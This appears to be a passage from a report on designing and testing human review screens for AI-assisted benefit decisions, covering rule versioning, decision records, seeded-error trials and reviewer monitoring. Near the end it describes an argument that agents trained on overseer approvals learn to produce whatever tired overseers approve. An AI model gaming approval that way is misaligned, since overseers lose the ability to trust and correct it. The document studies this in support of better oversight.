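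Jacques and colleagues recorded the signs of authority but didn't check whether the pages were accurate, so the commercial pages may have been good. They also didn't test how people respond to these signs. The study shows only that the signs are a bad substitute for knowing who published a page and why.

Hiding the source doesn't solve the problem either. In their earlier fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues left out source names to avoid bias and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to work out the source from the format, the language and, most often, the statistics. One said they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the screen didn't show who the sources were. In the invented claim, an anonymous "41.5 metres" might seem more scientific than "about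 40 metres", even if both were guesses.

### Showing the grounds

A better display would let the reviewer see why a source deserves weight and disagree if the grounds are wrong. The software could do this in four steps:

1. **Name the source.** Give the author, their profession and the date, instead of a badge such as "trusted source".
2. **State its role in this decision.** Say whether it sets the rule or provides evidence, and on which point.
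3. **Show the ground for its rank.** List the facts that add to or reduce its weight, each with a link to the passage it came from. If the document doesn't state the method, the screen should say so.
4. **Let the reviewer contest it.** The reviewer should be able to mark a ground as wrong and add a short note, without erasing the original. As with overriding a prediction, this should take no more work than accepting it.

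For the two documents in the invented claim, the result might be:

| | GP letter | Specialist's report |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The claimant's GP, March 2025 | Consultant in rehabilitation medicine, September 2026 |
| Role | Evidence of walking distance in 2025 and of medical history | Evidence of walking distance now |
| Grounds for more weight | Has treated the claimant for nine years | Expert on mobility; measured the distance |
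| Grounds for less weight | Recorded the claimant's estimate; 18 months older | Saw the claimant once |
| A possible objection | "The GP tested this too; see page 2" | "The claimant had fallen the week before" |

Kapadia and colleagues recommend something similar for financial advice, with a separate layer where users can see who wrote or reviewed the advice. None of these studies tested whether such a layer helps people catch errors. The layer also adds text, so an office might show the first two rows and let the reviewer open the rest.

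In this invented example, the specialist's evidence on current mobility carries more weight than the GP's, and the office should grant the benefit. But the specialist could still be wrong, because the claimant may have had an unusually bad day or the specialist may have mistyped the distance. The DWP's guidance for contradictory evidence is to try to resolve the discrepancy and, if that fails, to decide which account is more probable.

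The reviewer can start by asking how large an error would change the outcome. The specialist's figure of 40 metres is only 10 metres below the limit, so a modest error could change it. An error of that size is unlikely if the specialist measured the corridor, but quite possible if they judged the distance by eye. Their job title doesn't show which method they used, so if the report doesn't either, the reviewer should ask.

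## Showing which versions of the model, rules and documents were used

Suppose the specialist in the invented claim confirms that they measured the 40 metres along a corridor. The reviewer now has the right distance and good reason to believe it, but will still refuse the claim if the screen shows the limit as 20 metres, which was correct until 30 June 2026. To catch this error, the reviewer needs to know which version of the rule the prediction used, meaning the rule as it stood at a particular time, with an identifier and a date.

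### What can change

Rules are only one of the things that have versions:

| What changes | Invented example | Where the version belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The limit rises from 20 m to 50 m | On the screen, with the date it took effect |
| Case documents | The specialist sends a corrected report | On the screen, with a mark beside any document the model did not use |
| Model | The developer retrains it on newer claims | In the record, and on the screen for a while after a change |
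| Decision cut-off | The model now needs a score of 0.80 to propose refusal, up from 0.75 | In the record |
| Prompt or configuration | An instruction changes from "use the GP's letter" to "use the latest medical report" | In the record |
| Display | The prediction moves from the top of the screen to the bottom | In the record |

The last column is a judgement about what a reviewer can act on. A reviewer who sees "rule version 6" can look up version 7, but "model 3.2" helps only if they know what that model tends to get wrong. Someone investigating the refusal a year later needs all six items. The cut-off alone could explain the refusal, because the invented model's score of 0.78 leads to a proposed refusal with a cut-off of 0.75 but not with one of 0.80. The investigator also needs to know which display was used, because its layout affects how many errors reviewers catch.

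### When a rule took effect and when the office loaded it

Suppose the office has corrected the invented model's other mistake, so that it now uses the specialist's report. The dates are:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | Version 7 takes effect |
| 5 October | The model reads "40 metres", applies version 6 and proposes refusal |
| 12 October | The office loads version 7 |
| 14 October | The reviewer opens the claim |

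The model has read the file correctly, and the refusal is still wrong. If the screen shows the version that is loaded on 14 October, the reviewer will see "version 7" beside a refusal that came from version 6, and will reasonably assume that the software applied the 50-metre limit. The label therefore has to give the version used for this prediction. A warning could say:

> This prediction used rule version 6 (limit 20 m), which ended on 30 June 2026. Version 7 (limit 50 m) applies to this claim. At 40 m, the result changes from refuse to grant.

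The software produces it by comparing the period of the claim with the dates each version was in force, then applying the limit from the correct version to the distance the claimant can walk. The final sentence shows the reviewer that the difference between versions matters in this case. If the claimant could walk 200 metres, both versions would lead to refusal, and a small note would be enough.

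The warning can't appear until the software has information about version 7, which might not happen until 12 October. An office can reduce that risk by entering the start date of a new rule as soon as the government publishes it, even if the software can't apply the rule yet. The screen could also show when someone last compared the loaded rule with the official text. A reviewer who sees "Version 6, last checked 3 May 2026" in October should suspect that the rule may be out of date.

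The newest version isn't always the right one either. If the invented claim also covered June, and version 7 did not apply to earlier periods, a distance of 40 metres would not qualify for June but would qualify from July.

Database designers call the date when a fact became true its "valid time" and the date when the system recorded it its "transaction time". The office needs both to find every refusal it issued between 1 July and 12 October to someone who could walk more than 20 metres but no more than 50, and reopen those claims. If it kept only the July date, it would look as if the software had been applying version 7 since then.

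### The decision record, field by field

Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, describes a record for a model that answers YES, NO or TBD. TBD means that the evidence is insufficient, and the system can send such cases to a person. Applied to the invented claim, with "refuse" as YES, the record would look like this:

| Field | Invented claim |
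|---|---|
| Input identifier | Claim 4471 |
| Model identifier | Mobility benefit model |
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Probabilities | Refuse 0.78, grant 0.14, TBD 0.08 |
| Operating threshold | 0.75 |
| Policy version | Routing policy 12 |
| Final label | Refuse |
| Additional signals in use | None |

An auditor can use these fields to recalculate the result. The system gives the most likely answer if its probability reaches the threshold, and TBD otherwise. Here the probability of "refuse" is 0.78, which is above the threshold of 0.75, so the answer is "refuse". With a threshold of 0.80, the system would have sent the claim to a person without a proposed decision. Because the threshold is separate from the model, the office can change it without retraining the model, and the record shows which of them changed.

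The model version is worth recording because two versions can have the same main performance score but different error rates. Chandrasekaran compared a model with a refined version. Both scored 0.825, but the rate of high-confidence errors fell from 5.6% to 4.9% with the refined version.

"Policy" in this record means the thresholds and fallback rules, not the law. An auditor could replay the invented decision a hundred times, get "refuse" every time, and never learn that the limit was 20 metres. The input identifier leads to the claim, but the file may have grown since October. A benefit office would need to add more fields:

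| Added field | Invented claim |
|---|---|
| Legal rule used | Version 6, in force until 30 June 2026 |
| Rule loaded next | Version 7, in force from 1 July, loaded on 12 October |
| Documents used | Specialist's report, September 2026, with a saved copy |
| Documents not used | GP's letter, March 2025 |
| Prompt and settings | Configuration 9; limit set to 20 m |
| Display | Layout 4; prediction shown first; no rule warning |
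| Reviewer's decision | Confirmed refusal, 14 October |

The AI Act does not specifically require the display field for most systems. If a language model wrote any of the text on the screen, the office should save that text as well as the prompt, because the same prompt can produce different wording on another run. Chandrasekaran tested the model's predictions but did not test whether the record helps anyone investigate a decision.

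### Why a better model can make a team worse

Reviewers who use a model for long enough learn where it goes wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces the model with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, for whom she still trusts its predictions.

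Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right

Suppose the old model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 850, but the new one is wrong in 60 of the 800 that the old one got right. It is still right in the other 740, so compatibility is 740/800, or 92.5%. With the same two accuracy figures, compatibility could be anywhere from 81.25% to 100%, so someone told only that accuracy has risen from 80% to 85% can't tell how many new mistakes to expect.

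Suppose ideal reviewers know exactly which 200 cases the old model gets wrong and always decide those correctly themselves. Together with the old model, they get all 1,000 cases right. If they keep the same habits after the update, they accept the 60 new errors and get 940 right. The team's accuracy falls by six percentage points even though the model's rises by five. Real reviewers know a model's weaknesses much less precisely, so they have less accuracy to lose.

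Bansal and colleagues found a drop of this kind in a game. Online workers judged 150 objects, and for each one they could either accept an AI's answer or get the correct answer but earn nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Since the AI was right 80% of the time, always accepting would earn nothing on average, and workers could profit only by learning which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Teams did worse than they would have done with the old model when the update introduced new kinds of error, but better when it only removed errors. Performance settled again as workers learned the new pattern, but they saw the result after every object, which few benefits reviewers do.

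The researchers also retrained models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. Compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%, although every new model performed better overall. The updates were drastic, increasing the number of training examples from 200 to 5,000, so a routine update might lower compatibility far less.

Developers can penalise new errors during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

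A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the old model's correct answers. At first this reduces the new model's accuracy only a little, but pushing compatibility very high can reduce it a lot. A benefit office may reasonably accept a few unfamiliar errors to get a much better model, provided that reviewers find out where those errors are.

Compatibility also depends on which version of the rule was used to label the test cases. If the office tests a new model on cases labelled under version 6 of the invented rule, the model will appear to have introduced an error when it correctly grants the benefit at 40 metres under version 7. The office has to relabel its test cases under version 7 before calculating the score.

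A good score for an updated model doesn't explain why its output changed in a particular case. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) uses the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to understand how or why an update changed a system's behaviour. A doctor might enter identical details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses, and the newer one isn't necessarily better. Two hospitals that update their copies separately could also get different diagnoses from identical details on the same day, so a version number should also identify the copy.

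### What people do with news of an update

No experiment seems to have measured whether a version label on the screen changes reviewers' decisions. The argument for showing the rule version is mainly logical, since reviewers can't apply a 50-metre limit they don't know about. There is some indirect evidence for showing the model version.

People are poor at noticing an unannounced change. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025; first released in 2023), 252 people used face recognition software to match American Civil War portraits. Each person did eight searches, and the software switched at random between a 2017 model and a 2021 model. Asked whether the model had changed since the previous search, participants were right 48.87% of the time, even though the 2017 model returned an average of 378 results and the 2021 model an average of 20. They reported a change after 57% of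 real changes, but also after 62% of searches where the model had not changed.

With the new model, participants found 62.64% of the matches available in the results, compared with 56.05% with the old one. The share of their chosen matches that were correct was almost the same (81.10% and 80.59%). Participants therefore benefited somewhat from a better model without knowing they had it, although the shorter lists may have helped as much as the better matching.

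In a second study, ten regular users of a photo identification site could switch between models labelled "old" and "new". They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Despite the labels, the users didn't share an understanding of how the models differed. One thought the new model read writing on the photographs, and some thought the old one was slower, though both took the same time. Mohanty and colleagues had no comparison group without labels and did not score these users' identifications, so the study can't show whether the labels helped.

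An announcement can also make people too trusting. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people identified shapes or animals with a simulated AI whose accuracy fell from 80% to 20% and then recovered. Just before the recovery, some participants read a message saying that the developers had updated the model. They ended up trusting the AI about 0.7 points more on a seven-point scale than people who saw no message, although it was equally accurate for both groups. The message also acknowledged their lost trust and expressed hope of regaining it, so it was more persuasive than a version number. But the result suggests that reviewers may read "updated" as "fixed", which would be dangerous if the update had introduced new errors.

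A warning that an update may have made things worse might not correct this. In a study of flattering chatbots, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice.

An update can also change the reasons for a model's predictions without changing the predictions. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested such updates with predictions about poisonous mushrooms and loan defaults. Participants noticed when the explanations changed, but there was no reliable evidence that this affected how often they followed the predictions. All participants knew about the update, so the results don't show the effect of announcing it.

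Showing people what an update changes looks more promising. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained a software agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. After each of five updates, most of them watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who watched both versions on the board where the versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who watched them on the board they had just used for training. Another group only received a notice of the update and couldn't choose a version, so the study can't show how well a notice alone would have worked.

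The researchers could pick the most revealing board because this was a game and they knew every score. A benefit office would instead need past claims with reliable outcomes. It could then introduce a new model by showing reviewers a few claims where the old and new predictions differ, including some the new model gets wrong. For the invented rule change, one claim with a distance of 40 metres would be enough.

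## Putting the screen together, testing it and watching it in use

For the invented claim, one screen has to show two medical documents, a rule that has changed, and a prediction based on the wrong document and the wrong version of the rule. The layout below assumes that the model made its prediction from the GP's letter and version 6, before the office loaded version 7.

### The assembled screen

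The reviewer meets the elements in this order:

| Step | Visible at once | Opens on request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | "How far can the claimant walk?" and the period of the claim | Earlier decisions on the claim |
| 2. Rule | Version 7: limit 50 m, in force since 1 July 2026, with the date someone last checked it | The full text, and version 6 |
| 3. File | A list of every document, including missing and illegible ones | Each document in full |
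| 4. Medical evidence | The GP's letter and the specialist's report side by side, open at the sentence about walking, with author, date and method | The grounds for giving each source more or less weight |
| 5. Findings | Empty fields for the distance, its source, and the limit with its version | Nothing |
| 6. Prediction | "Refuse", with its reason and a warning | The values and settings the model used |
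| 7. Decision | "Grant", "Refuse" and "Ask for more information", with a line for the reason | Nothing |

The last two steps appear only when the reviewer has filled in the fields in step 5. Step 6 then reads:

> The model proposes refusal because the 200 m in the GP letter (March 2025, page 1) exceeds the 20 m in rule version 6. It used one of the two medical documents. Version 6 ended on 30 June 2026. Under version 7, the specialist's figure of 40 m leads to a grant.

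The last sentence gives a second chance to a reviewer who entered the figure of 200 metres from the GP's letter. The list of documents doesn't show which ones the model used until step 6, because an earlier mark beside the GP's letter would draw the reviewer's attention to it.

Step 5 asks for facts, not a provisional verdict, because people who gave a verdict first in Spillner and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong predictions. Asking for facts may avoid this problem, but that is a guess. The office can still tell what the reviewer thought beforehand, since 40 metres and a 50-metre limit imply a grant.

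The screen deliberately omits the model's 78% confidence figure and feature attributions, because they would not reveal either of the model's mistakes. It also omits a trust score and a written summary that reviewers could read instead of the two short passages. The model's version number and the layout number are left off the screen but kept in the record, where an investigator can find them.

Most of these choices have some experimental support, but nobody has tested them together. The screen is also slow.

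### A faster layout for a long queue

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that proper review is possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases that need review, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the reviewers' available time. Suppose an office has 200 claims a week, each needing 40 minutes, and four reviewers with 30 hours each. Proper review would take about 133 hours, but the reviewers have only 120, so they will probably shorten their reviews rather than let the queue grow. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

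One alternative is a compact card for each claim, with the prediction, the quoted sentence, the current limit and the number of documents used, all visible without scrolling. A claim goes to the full screen if the walking distances in its file lead to different outcomes under the current rule. If 50 of the 200 claims go to the full screen and a card takes four minutes, the week's work falls to 43 hours, or to 52 if the office also sends a random tenth of the other claims there.

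The invented claim would go to the full screen. But if the specialist's report had scanned badly and the software had found no distance in it, the reviewer would see only a compact card with a refusal at the top. Reviewers who use the compact layout don't read the file themselves, so they miss most of the errors that software can't detect. The layout also encourages reviewers to reject claims at a glance, as the ICO found recruiters doing with "red" candidates. A UK office that used cards for refusals would risk making solely automated decisions, so it might use them only for proposed grants.

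Sending a claim to the full screen helps only if the reviewer then corrects it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food benefits in which an AI flags likely errors and people check the flags. In the version that combines these checks with ordinary review, flagged cases skip ordinary review, so an error left uncorrected at the first check remains. In the simulation, 24 jurisdictions reached the target when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged to them instead of 80%, and 25 did when the AI detected 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%. An office should therefore also recheck a sample of the claims that have been through the full screen.

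### Running a trial

An office can find out which screen catches more errors by running an experiment:

1. **Choose cases with known answers.** Take closed claims and have two experienced officials decide each one from the whole file, without the prediction. Report the claims they disagree about separately. Dropping them would make the trial easier than the job.
2. **Include seeded errors.** A seeded error is a case with a known wrong prediction, placed in the queue to see whether reviewers catch it.
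3. **Assign reviewers to screens at random.** If they choose, the careful ones may all pick the same screen.
4. **Keep everything else the same.** Both groups should get the same mix of cases, the same time and the same information about how often the model is wrong.
5. **Record each decision and how long it took.**
6. **Report right and wrong predictions separately**, as reliance or as discrimination and threshold, and break down the wrong ones by kind of error.

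What reviewers are told about the error rate could greatly affect how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on AI reviewers checking drafts for a wrong figure. Their instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes ÷ 600). In almost every review, the AI checked either every line or none, and it switched from none to all when the stated error rate was close to that break-even point. People are unlikely to be so consistent, but a trial in which they expect many errors could still show far more checking than the office will get in ordinary use.

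The seeded errors should resemble the model's real ones, including omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Together, the AI systems he tested caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Human reviewers may differ, but the invented claim depends on a missing document, which is plainly harder to notice than a wrong number on the page.

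*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), another test of AI systems, uses a clean copy of each scientific paper and three copies with a few errors of different kinds and severity. A test of human reviewers could borrow this design. For the invented claim, one version of the file could have a correct prediction, a second a prediction that used the old limit, and a third a prediction that missed the specialist's report. Each reviewer would see only one version. The version with the correct prediction would show how often people object when nothing is wrong.

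### How many judgements the trial needs

Suppose reviewers using the current screen decide correctly on 50% of wrong predictions, and the office wants to detect a rise to 65%. The usual formula for the number of judgements per screen is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.65. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power).

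n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 166

A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 170. Detecting a rise to only 60% would take about 390.

The 170 judgements for each screen have to be on *wrong* predictions. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, reviewers would have to work through about 1,700 ordinary cases per screen to reach that number, and the office would have to establish the right answer to all of them to know which predictions were wrong. Trials therefore seed errors, which means deliberately including predictions already known to be wrong.

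The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent, which they aren't if one reviewer makes several. A careless reviewer is careless ten times. If each reviewer judges m wrong predictions, the office should multiply the 170 by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike one reviewer's judgements are. With ρ at 0.1, which is an assumption the office should check in a pilot:

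| Wrong predictions per reviewer | Judgements per screen | Reviewers per screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 5 | 238 | 48 |
| 10 | 323 | 33 |
| 20 | 493 | 25 |

Each screen needs at least 17 reviewers, however many cases each person judges. If each reviewer judged 50 cases, ten of them with wrong predictions, at 40 minutes a case, the trial would take each reviewer about 33 hours and the office about 1,100 hours per screen. It would include enough correct predictions to detect a rise from 5% to 12.5% in the share wrongly overturned, which is the difference between the invented screens A and B, but not a much smaller rise.

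Few offices can spare 66 reviewers for a week. A smaller office could join with others, or have each reviewer use both screens in random order. Having reviewers use both screens requires fewer people, but habits from the first screen may carry over to the second.

### Seeding changes what it measures

People miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Seeding errors makes them less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters, with each target present in a tenth of the ordinary trials. They then added trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, detection of the more frequently seeded letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9% in the ordinary trials. In another, the researchers seeded only one of the two letters,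 and detection of the other didn't improve.

Finding a T is very different from reading a medical report. Still, if an office seeds only outdated rules, its reviewers may get better at spotting outdated rules but no better at noticing missing documents, and the catch rate will look excellent. This should distort the comparison between two screens less than the catch rate itself, because both groups see the same seeds.

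Airports have the longest experience with seeding. Their software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose hit rate is too low, and these screeners must pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one airport. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% of them unrealistic in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners can recognise some of the fakes, the 88% overstates the share of real weapons they would find. The safest seeds for a benefit office are errors its own model has made, in files that look like any others.

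### Keeping seeded cases away from real people

An office should never attach a false prediction to a live claim, even if it plans to intercept the result, because a wrongful refusal can leave someone without money for months. The airport test carries less risk, since the screener learns within seconds that the gun was a projection and the passenger walks on. The office can instead use an invented claim, or a copy of a closed one with the names and other identifying details changed. Either kind needs a hidden marker that stops the software from sending letters, changing payments or adding the decision to training data. Someone should check each day that no seeded cases remain in the queue.

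The reviewer should learn that a case was seeded as soon as they submit a decision, so that they don't ring a GP about a fictitious patient. Becker and colleagues also recommend immediate feedback, particularly on missed targets. In a trial, the office may prefer to delay feedback until the end, since it teaches people what to look for. Some seeded cases should have correct predictions, and the wrong predictions should include improper grants as well as improper refusals. Otherwise reviewers may learn to grant any case they think is seeded.

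Seeded cases still take a little reviewing time away from real claimants. A reviewer who gets two a week, at 40 minutes each, spends 80 minutes a week on them.

Seeding errors to test reviewers means deceiving them. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information among the options to consider. An office can tell reviewers in advance that it seeds errors, roughly how often, and what it does with the results, without spoiling the test. It should be very careful about judging individuals, because a reviewer who catches 70% of errors in the long run and sees eight in a month will catch half or fewer about one month in five by chance.

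### Long series in the laboratory and at work

Most experiments on overreliance give people one case after another, which may produce some of the overreliance they find. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked 47 people to identify the occupations in 50 short biographies. The model's prediction was wrong for one biography in every five. Among people who did all 50 in one sitting, acceptance of wrong predictions rose by an estimated 1.5 percentage points with each block of five, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. They also spent less and less time on each biography.

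Fatigue would explain this, but so would growing trust in the model. To separate the two, the researchers had other participants do five biographies at a time with at least an hour between sessions. If fatigue were the cause, these participants should have relied on the model less. In the block-by-block analysis they instead relied on it more on average, although overreliance fell slightly over the series among those who saw no explanations. The study had too few participants to settle much, and they complained about having ten sessions, so the breaks may not have been restful.

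If long series of cases cause the problem, the laboratory results exaggerate the danger for a doctor who consults a model twice a day, but they may not for people who work through queues. The University of Queensland (2025) reported on interviews with content moderators in India who routinely got about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, a far heavier load than 50 biographies. They had 15 to 20 seconds for each item and commonly chose whichever decision took the least time. A trial should be about as long as the reviewers' normal queue, and the office should compare the first cases with the last.

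### What to watch afterwards

The benefit of a display can fade as reviewers gain practice, so a good trial result may not last. Most offices already log how often reviewers override the model, how long they spend and which documents they open, but each of these measures is misleading on its own.

Take two invented reviewers who each handle 1,000 cases, in which the model is wrong 100 times:

| | Reviewer P | Reviewer Q |
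|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions overridden (of 100) | 80 | 15 |
| Right predictions overridden (of 900) | 20 | 85 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This comparison would identify a reviewer who never overrides a model known to make mistakes. But the override rates of P and Q both match the model's 10% error rate exactly, and Q is nearly useless. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends that offices read individual cases as well. A falling rate is ambiguous too, because either the model has improved or the reviewers have given up.

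A drop in the time per claim from 40 minutes to 25 may mean that reviewers have become skilled, or that they skim. A long time may only mean that a reviewer left the file open during lunch. Counting opened documents is no use on the assembled screen, because both medical documents open automatically. On other screens it only measures clicks, and in Kornowicz's experiment people often clicked both evidence buttons within seconds. Reviewers will also click the buttons because they know that the office is counting.

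The logs are more useful alongside results from cases with known answers. If reviewers take less time but still catch the seeded errors, they have probably just got faster. The office should worry if they take less time and catch fewer of those errors. It should also track how reviewers handle seeded cases where the prediction is correct, because otherwise it will reward them for objecting to everything.

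Seeds reveal only the kinds of error that somebody thought of. To find others, a second reviewer can decide a random sample of finished claims without seeing the prediction or the first decision. The sample has to be fairly large, since finding no errors in 100 claims is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%. Appeals also help, but a low number of appeals doesn't prove that the decisions are good because, as *Just AI Governance* points out, people may not know how to object or may be afraid to.

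### What reviewing does to the reviewers

Almost all of this research measures what reviewers do in an hour or two. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of the conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

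The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive, and one called it "like a chore". They couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. Mostly they didn't, because the course team wanted to check the quality of the comments first and the researchers used them only once, to revise the assistant's instructions in week 9. The tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and the reverse in another.

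In the last few weeks the tutors had a new interface. They liked its filter for choosing which conversations to read and its page for sharing odd ones with each other, but they still doubted whether the work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody in charge has to set the standard an interface displays, and that no layout can make up for corrections that have no effect. The study had eight tutors and didn't count the errors they caught, so it can't show that bored reviewers miss more. It does suggest something easy for the benefit office to try. If a reviewer reports that the model used version 6, the office could tell them when someone has fixed it.

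Boredom is one of many influences on reviewers. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews the literature on content moderation and identifies 14 factors that affect whether people are meaningfully involved in semi-automated decisions. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) assesses such factors for consumer lending. Reviews like these can help an office decide what to inspect besides the screen, but it would still need its own trial to learn whether its reviewers catch errors.

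Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a more alarming argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They are writing about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own while a person approves or monitors them. They argue that overseeing an agent requires expertise and a clear picture of what it is doing, and that people maintain both by doing the work the agent now does. So the better the agent becomes, the less practice its overseer gets, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the system learns to produce whatever tired overseers approve.

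One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent keeps acting while the person tries to follow. They also respond to the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, arguing that using an explanation requires the skills people are losing.

The position paper reports no experiment of its own, and much of the evidence it cites comes from other kinds of work, such as writing essays or programming with AI. Its point about overload applies less to a benefits reviewer, who sees one prediction about one claim, than to someone supervising an agent. Its point about lost practice applies equally to both. A reviewer who has confirmed proposed refusals for three years may no longer know how to decide a claim from the file. The loop it describes could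 also occur if the office retrains its model on confirmed decisions and includes a wrongly confirmed refusal of the invented claim as a correct example.

Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations include breaks, rotation between tasks, seeded errors and regular work without AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds a check on the work without AI, which is to measure periodically how many seeded faults reviewers catch unaided. The benefit office could withhold the prediction on one claim in twenty, chosen at random. Reviewers have to decide those claims anyway, so the office would lose only the time the prediction would have saved, and it would get a steady supply of decisions that the model hasn't influenced.
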